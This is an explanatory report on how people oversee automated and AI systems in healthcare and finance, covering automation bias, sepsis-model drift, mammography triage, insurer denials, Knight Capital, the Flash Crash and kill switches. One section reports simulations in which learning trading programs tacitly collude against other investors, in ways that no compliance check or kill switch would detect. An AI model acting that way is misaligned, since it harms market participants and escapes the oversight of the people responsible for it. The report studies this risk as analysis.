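Directing doctors' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong would be a better remedy than telling them to be more careful with everything, which would make them slower and could lead them to reject more good advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 doctors who had received AI training. Each doctor assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

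One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give the doctors a realistic idea of how often it errs. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown beside a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced this rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families.

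Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so it might be trivial or might make up for most of the points lost to flawed advice. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial does not show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since it separated doubtful recommendations from sound ones, while a general accuracy figure is the same for every case. In the heart-sound experiment, a general figure of 96% may even have done harm.

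The traffic light uses other AI systems to find the first one's errors. That should work well for errors that researchers have planted in ChatGPT's answers, because the other models are unlikely to make the same ones. Real errors may be harder to catch because language models are trained on much of the same text, so three of them may give the same wrong answer as the fourth. The doctor would then see a green light beside a bad recommendation, and might check it less carefully than with no light. A hospital could measure how often bad recommendations get a green light by running the system on old cases with known diagnoses.

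### One reader or two

In all of these arrangements, a doctor reviews the AI's answer to each case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two should read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

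The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the same women.

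| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because a programme could find more cancers at screening by picking up slow-growing ones and still miss the dangerous ones. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, which rules out an increase of more than 20% but does not establish a reduction.

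Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. If a single reading halves the work on a mammogram, nearly nine in ten mammograms must have had only one reader. Most women's scans therefore had one fewer human check, and the radiologists still found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

The software may have helped partly by changing how often radiologists encountered a cancer. In Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found. If the same share held in Sweden, about one in 20 of the mammograms with two readers would have contained a cancer found at screening, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. Radiologists probably search harder when they know that a group of mammograms contains many cancers, and the low-prevalence effect is probably weaker in that group.

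In the Norwegian data, the software gave its top score to only 45% of the interval cancers. The rest would have gone to one radiologist, who would also have seen the low score. The July 2026 eye-tracking study suggests that a radiologist who sees a low score is more likely to miss a cancer than one working without AI. MASAI's overall results include any such harm, and the gains elsewhere outweighed it.

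MASAI had no group in which AI worked alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, and her colleagues are now running the same software on the standard group's mammograms to see whether AI changes how well radiologists read low-risk and high-risk scans. MASAI also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

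The benefit may depend on having a second reader to reassign. In American clinics, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Ambinder and colleagues compared scans from 2024 and 2025, read with a closely related version of the same software, with scans from the two years before and found no significant benefit, AuntMinnie reports. The study was not randomised and used three-dimensional mammograms, so it does not contradict MASAI, but it suggests that giving AI to a single reader is not enough.

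Some studies have tested AI without having a specialist review every result. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, in which no radiologist read the two-thirds of mammograms that AI had classified as low risk. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system that screens for eye disease correctly identified 87.2% of those who had it, with no specialist checking its results at the clinic.

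A radiologist in the Spanish arrangement cannot correct a low score, because the scan never reaches them. Whoever chooses the software and sets the cutoff score controls which scans a radiologist reads. A software update can move women across that cutoff without anyone at the hospital changing a rule. In the Norwegian comparison, a newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but was no better at identifying the interval cancers they had missed.

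## Can a hospital or insurer notice a failing AI system and stop it?

A hospital can notice failures that no single doctor can see. Suppose a sepsis alert used to catch 80% of cases and now catches 60%. If a hospital has 200 doctors and 1,000 sepsis patients a year, the average doctor treats five of them, and the alert now misses two of those five instead of one. A doctor could easily put that down to chance, but across the hospital, missed cases have doubled from 200 to 400.

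A hospital of this size that tracked the alert's catch rate could detect the drop in about a month. One with 50 sepsis patients a year would need about 20 months to see as many cases, and until then a few extra misses could easily be due to chance. Small hospitals also have fewer staff to do the tracking.

### How a model gets worse without changing

A clinical model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because the hospital around it changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) lists the main causes, including changes in patients, medical practice, equipment and the codes staff use to record diagnoses. For example, if a hospital starts ordering a blood test for everyone instead of only for very ill patients, a model that treats the test as a sign of danger will overestimate the risk for healthy people.

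In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts, which came from the records company Epic, because Covid-19 patients were setting off too many false ones. Andrew Wong and colleagues later found that Epic's sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Michigan could act quickly because its model was raising too many alerts, and the constant interruptions were hard to miss. When a model raises too few alerts, staff see no sign that anything is wrong. To find the missed cases, the hospital has to work out afterwards which patients had sepsis and check whether the model flagged them.

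### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The researchers measured 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

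Epic disputed the study, partly over what counted as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which were too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects an infection orders antibiotics, which raises the patient's score, so the model could appear to predict something the doctor already knew. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

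The sepsis model may never have worked well at Michigan, rather than getting worse over time. Its accuracy elsewhere ranged from worse than guessing (0.47) to good (0.83), according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could learn how accurate the model was for its own patients only by testing it on them.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can adjust it using records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84.

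The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The four health systems would also need to set their alerts at very different scores. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need alerts to start at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set them at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases.

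Even this test may have overstated the model's accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, so a false alert may end up being counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

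By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of Epic's model. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. The new version was better, but Epic's customers still had to install and test it.

### How many hospitals check?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey in which 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI. Of these, 82% said they had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models, and 79% said they monitored at least some after installation, but only 58% monitored all or most. Another 18% did not know whether they monitored any, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

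A hospital may evaluate an AI system without testing it on data from its own patients. Healthcare Dive reported on a study of 2023 data by Nong and colleagues, in which 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them locally for bias. Hospitals that had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to run these tests.

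In the 2024 survey, three-quarters of hospitals said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluating AI, and a quarter named four. Sharing the job could bring in more expertise, but each might leave it to the others, the risk the Dagstuhl group identified in a hiring system.

A hospital can track a model's accuracy and still have no good way for staff to report problems with it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Some may have had one without reporting it. Without one, a nurse who keeps receiving useless alerts can ignore them or complain to a manager, but the complaint may never reach anyone who can change the model.

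Hospitals also have little guidance on when to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, calls for research into which measurements should trigger action. Until there is an agreed standard, a hospital could set its own limit before installing a system. For example, it could decide to suspend an alert that catches fewer than half of cases. Otherwise, staff may spend months arguing about whether a decline is serious enough to act on.

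### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI systems as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

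The exemption relies on doctors to catch errors. The law professor W. Nicholson Price argues that most of them lack the time or expertise, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He cites a system that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital instead of the disease. A doctor checking one X-ray could not have discovered this. Price wants developers to test AI with minimal help from clinicians before the FDA approves it, and experts to audit random samples of its results afterwards.

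The manufacturer of software that counts as a medical device usually has to show the FDA that the software is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, which often requires no new clinical trial. The manufacturer must later report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and must get FDA approval for significant changes unless the agency has already approved a plan for them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a missed cancer leads to a report only if someone connects it to the software. The FDA does not generally require hospitals to check whether a model still works.

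FDA clearance gives a hospital limited assurance. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, and a tool that measures an organ on a scan may not need a study of deaths.

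Manufacturers recall some faulty AI devices. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, so many faults were missed before sale but found soon afterwards.

### Eye tests without an eye doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no diagnosis.

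In a trial of 900 patients, this system found 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The repeat test gives the clinic another chance to find the one case in eight that the software misses, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for that later test to help.

Without the AI eye test, many patients would not be tested. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes either had the AI test at their regular clinic or were referred to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred.

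Google had more trouble when it introduced a similar system in Thailand. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that nurses often had to take the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and that the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Under the rules, these patients had to see a specialist even if the nurse thought the photograph was clear enough. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the Thai programme as one example of how hospitals and developers can leave it unclear who must monitor and correct clinical AI. But the nurses knew that something was wrong, because they had to deal with each rejected image. It would have been much harder for them to notice if the system had accepted the dark photographs and misread them.

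### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions as a legally recognised decision-maker. The system, from the company Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can renew only drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients, and it automatically refers some cases to a doctor.

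Utah published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So they disagreed with a recommended renewal in about six or seven of every 100 requests. Some of these disagreements may have been minor. But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and if they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, it may have made them more likely to agree. The state has begun an independent review.

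Doctors were still checking every renewal when Fierce Healthcare reported the pilot's results, so the results do not show what happens when the AI acts alone. Even if the AI made no dangerous errors in 250 patients, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. To rule out a rare but serious mistake, the pilot would need many more reviewed cases, or regular audits after doctors stop checking every renewal.

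In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require that the AI have access to the health record held by the patient's regular doctor. The memo compared the AI with doctors, who renew prescriptions with incomplete information too. The comparison is fair, but without that record the AI can miss a new diagnosis or a drug that interacts with the one being renewed, and it could make the same omission for thousands of patients.

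Utah's medical board wants the state to halt its AI prescription pilot, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). But the AI policy office approved the pilot, rather than the board. State and federal laws would not normally allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

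### Insurers' automated denials

An insurer's doctor can have the authority to overturn a denial but no time to consider it. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as justifying it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a doctor signed off on the denial.

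Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the doctors could reject 50 claims in ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine claims. It also said the reviews denied no one care because they came after treatment. But patients could still be billed, and doctors had only nominal control over whether that happened. California has since required a qualified professional to make decisions about medical necessity. Every PxDx denial already had a doctor's name on it, so the requirement will achieve little if professionals can meet it by approving denials in batches.

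UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over a more sophisticated tool. Its nH Predict algorithm estimates how long an older patient will need care, for example in a rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

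Staff may have had little freedom to depart from the guide. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had given staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If STAT's account is right, an employee who regularly used their own judgment would have missed the target.

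The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, UnitedHealth should have suspected a problem. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be applied to all denials. An insurer could find the real error rate by having doctors review a random sample of denials without seeing the algorithm's estimate. But insurers save money when patients accept wrong denials, so they have less reason than hospitals to look for such errors.

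In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents and at least partly granted the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The court had yet to decide whether the case could go ahead on behalf of all affected patients, or whether the algorithm had overruled anyone.

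### Can staff go back to working without AI?

A hospital that discovers a fault can switch the system off only if it has an acceptable fallback. The four health systems that tested Epic's new sepsis model already relied on the old one for patient care, so they could not compare the two while hiding both models' predictions from clinicians. They could have gone back to simple scores based on signs such as temperature and heart rate, but Wong and colleagues note that the new model outperforms those.

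Staff may also have lost some of their skill. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of the 648 done without it in the three months after. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain it.

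Critics of the study pointed out that the doctors had become much busier, which may have left them more tired or hurried. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 done with AI. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it three months earlier. AI usually raises detection, so something besides the doctors' skill had probably changed, though deskilling may still have contributed. The doctors might also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the software marking growths. If so, their detection rates might recover quickly once it was gone. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several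 months, then switching it off for everyone and tracking their detection rates.

Even fully skilled staff cannot replace an AI system if there are too few of them. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut radiologists' reading by 44%. If a screening programme reduced its radiologists' hours to match and then had to withdraw the software, it would need 79% more reading time than it had. It could keep some spare capacity by having radiologists read a share of mammograms without AI every week, which would also show whether they were getting worse at reading unaided.

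## Can people intervene in automated finance before the damage is done?

A trading firm may have only minutes to decide what to do about a faulty AI system, whereas a hospital can usually take a few days. Trading software can make thousands of trades while staff are still working out what is wrong. Banks also use automated systems to refuse loans, block payments and freeze accounts. People can reverse many of these decisions, but sometimes only after the customer has missed a rent payment.

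### Limits set in advance

Trading firms race each other to react to a change in price. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied these races on the London Stock Exchange and found that they typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs about 250,000 microseconds to react to something on a screen. If someone had to approve each order, the price would have moved long before they clicked, so people control this kind of trading mainly by deciding beforehand what the software may do.

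The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule.

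Firms and exchanges also have kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and stop it from sending new ones. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so the firm still has to sell whatever it bought by mistake. The switch may also cancel orders that were protecting the firm from further losses.

Some trading controls block an order outright, while others display a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup had both kinds in May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines and could dismiss them all without scrolling down. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6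 million.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, through an error that lasted about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a mistake in installing software.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which started that day. Knight's order router, SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new SMARS code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

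Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Power Peg used to count the shares it traded and stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When customers' orders reached the missed server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending new orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

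Staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or send alerts, and its reports ran late when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because those servers then began running Power Peg too.

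The 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it automatically. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have stopped the trading within about a second.

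Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS at any time, but they could see only that something was wrong, not what was causing it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but too little epistemic access. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted customers' genuine orders, which may be why staff tried to repair it first.

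Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for a year, and Knight's own review had concluded that the company complied with it. The review mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million in its first case under the rule.

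### How a five-second pause helped end the Flash Crash

Firms' combined orders can cause a crash even if each firm stays within its own limits. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt when a fund manager began selling $4.1 billion of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

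The fund manager used an algorithm that aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts.

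At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped, though one event cannot prove it. Five seconds was probably too short for most people to understand what was happening, but long enough for trading programs to reset and new buy orders to arrive.

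The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. The existing market-wide halt required a fall of at least 10%, and the Dow Jones index had fallen by about 9%. Regulators have since introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the market-wide thresholds:

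| Trigger in the United States | Result |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| A share stays at the edge of its permitted price band for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in that share |

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news, check their positions and change a program's instructions.

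A halt can also make investors sell sooner because they fear being unable to sell later. In January 2016, China began halting trading across the market when prices fell 5%, and again when they fell 7%. Both halts were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. The thresholds were so close together that after the first halt, investors had good reason to sell quickly before the second.

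### How much do financial firms let AI decide?

Knight's router and the fund manager's algorithm were conventional programs that followed fixed instructions, so engineers could later read those instructions and work out what had gone wrong. That is much harder with a machine-learning model, whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from past data. But a limit on trade size works just as well on such a model, because it applies regardless of the reason for the trade.

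Few financial firms say they have given AI much freedom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers. About 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

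About 100 firms completed the survey and described their own practices. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The newer 2% figure counts firms, whereas this one counts uses. Neither shows how closely people review the decisions still left to them.

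Giving agents more freedom would make it impractical for people to approve each action. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, considers it unrealistic to have a human in the loop for everything an agent does (*Agents of change*, speech, June 2026). The Bank is considering kill switches for AI trading instead (*Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, Computer Weekly, 2026). Knight's experience suggests these should work automatically, or at least come with clear instructions on when to use them.

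### When many firms use the same model

Suppose ten firms use the same AI model to interpret news, and it misreads an announcement as a sign that a bank is about to fail. Each firm sells $500 million of shares, which is within its own limit and breaks no rule. Together they sell $5 billion, more than the order that set off the Flash Crash, and no firm can see that the other nine are making the same mistake.

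The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned about this kind of reaction in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that agents responding to similar information could amplify market swings. A market-wide halt would interrupt the selling, but the models might start selling again when trading resumed, unless people at each firm had switched them off during the halt.

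British firms already depend on outside developers. In the 2026 survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important (also reported in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore affect many firms at once. These figures do not show that the firms use the same trading model, since two banks can run very different models on the same supplier's computers.

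British law lets the Treasury designate important suppliers as "critical third parties", which gives financial regulators direct powers over them. The Treasury had not designated any by April 2026. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, as saying the powers were "sitting unused". The Treasury expected to make its first designations in 2026.

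In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that most regulators were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on firms' dependence on suppliers. A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund had advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether to introduce new circuit breakers or change existing ones in response to AI trading.

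A fault at one bank can affect customers of other banks even if the banks don't share a model. On 16 November 2026, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions, and customers of Bank of America, Citigroup and other banks had trouble exchanging money with JPMorgan customers. JPMorgan said the bug was an isolated incident and not a cyberattack, according to Veiga (2026), in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*. There is no report that AI caused it. The other banks' systems were working, but their staff could not repair JPMorgan's.

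### Programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs may also learn to profit at other investors' expense without anyone instructing them to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. If these traders compete hard, their orders push the price towards that value and leave little profit, so they make more money if they all hold back.

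Each simulated trader used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program estimates how profitable each action is, updates the estimate after every trade, and comes to favour the actions that have paid best. The programs could not communicate, but they still earned higher profits than they would have under competition.

They did so in one of two ways, depending on the market. When prices were easy to interpret and the informed traders' orders did not move them too much, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish large price deviations with a spell of aggressive trading. The aggressive trading reduced everyone's profits, so each program did better by continuing to trade cautiously.

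In noisier markets, the programs avoided large trades because of a flaw in how they learned. Large trades had more variable results than small ones. If a large trade lost money through bad luck, a program might stop trying such trades and never learn that they were usually profitable. If a large trade did well through good luck, the program kept making them until their average result returned to normal, and a later run of bad luck could still make it stop. All the programs therefore ended up trading too cautiously, which raised profits for all of them. Dou and colleagues describe this as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

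The finance writer Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which these programs did not have (Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*). His objection to the word is fair and matters in court, because laws against collusion usually require an agreement. But other investors would get worse prices with or without an agreement.

A more serious reason for doubt is that the simulated traders all used the same algorithm and settings. Dou and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, so it does not show that real trading programs behave this way. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) looks for collusive behaviour among more complex learning programs that carry out large orders. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee,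 also named collusion as a risk in November.

If trading programs do learn to collude, a kill switch will be little help, because nobody will know when to use it. A compliance officer examining one program would find no messages to competitors, no instruction to collude and no broken limits. A regulator with data from the whole market could compare profits and prices, but would struggle to tell collusion from ordinary caution.

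### Refused loans and frozen accounts

A lender usually has time for a person to check an individual customer's application. A bank may have only seconds to stop a fraudulent payment, so its software often blocks suspicious payments first, and people correct the mistakes afterward.

| Automated decision | Who can reverse it | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Declined card payment | Often the customer, by confirming that the payment is genuine | Minutes |
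| Suspicious bank transfer in the UK | The bank's fraud staff | Up to four business days |
| Account frozen over suspected money laundering in the UK | The bank, often after asking the National Crime Agency for consent | Seven working days for the agency to reply, and at least another 31 days if it refuses |
| Refused loan in the United States | The lender | No deadline for reconsidering |

Most of the payments that fraud-detection software blocks may be genuine, even if the software is good. Suppose a bank handles ten million payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, and its software blocks 80% of the fraudulent payments and only 0.5% of the genuine ones. It stops 8,000 fraudulent payments but also blocks 49,950 genuine ones, so about 86% of the blocks are mistakes. That may be acceptable if customers can release a payment by answering a text message, but it is much less acceptable if the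 bank freezes the whole account.

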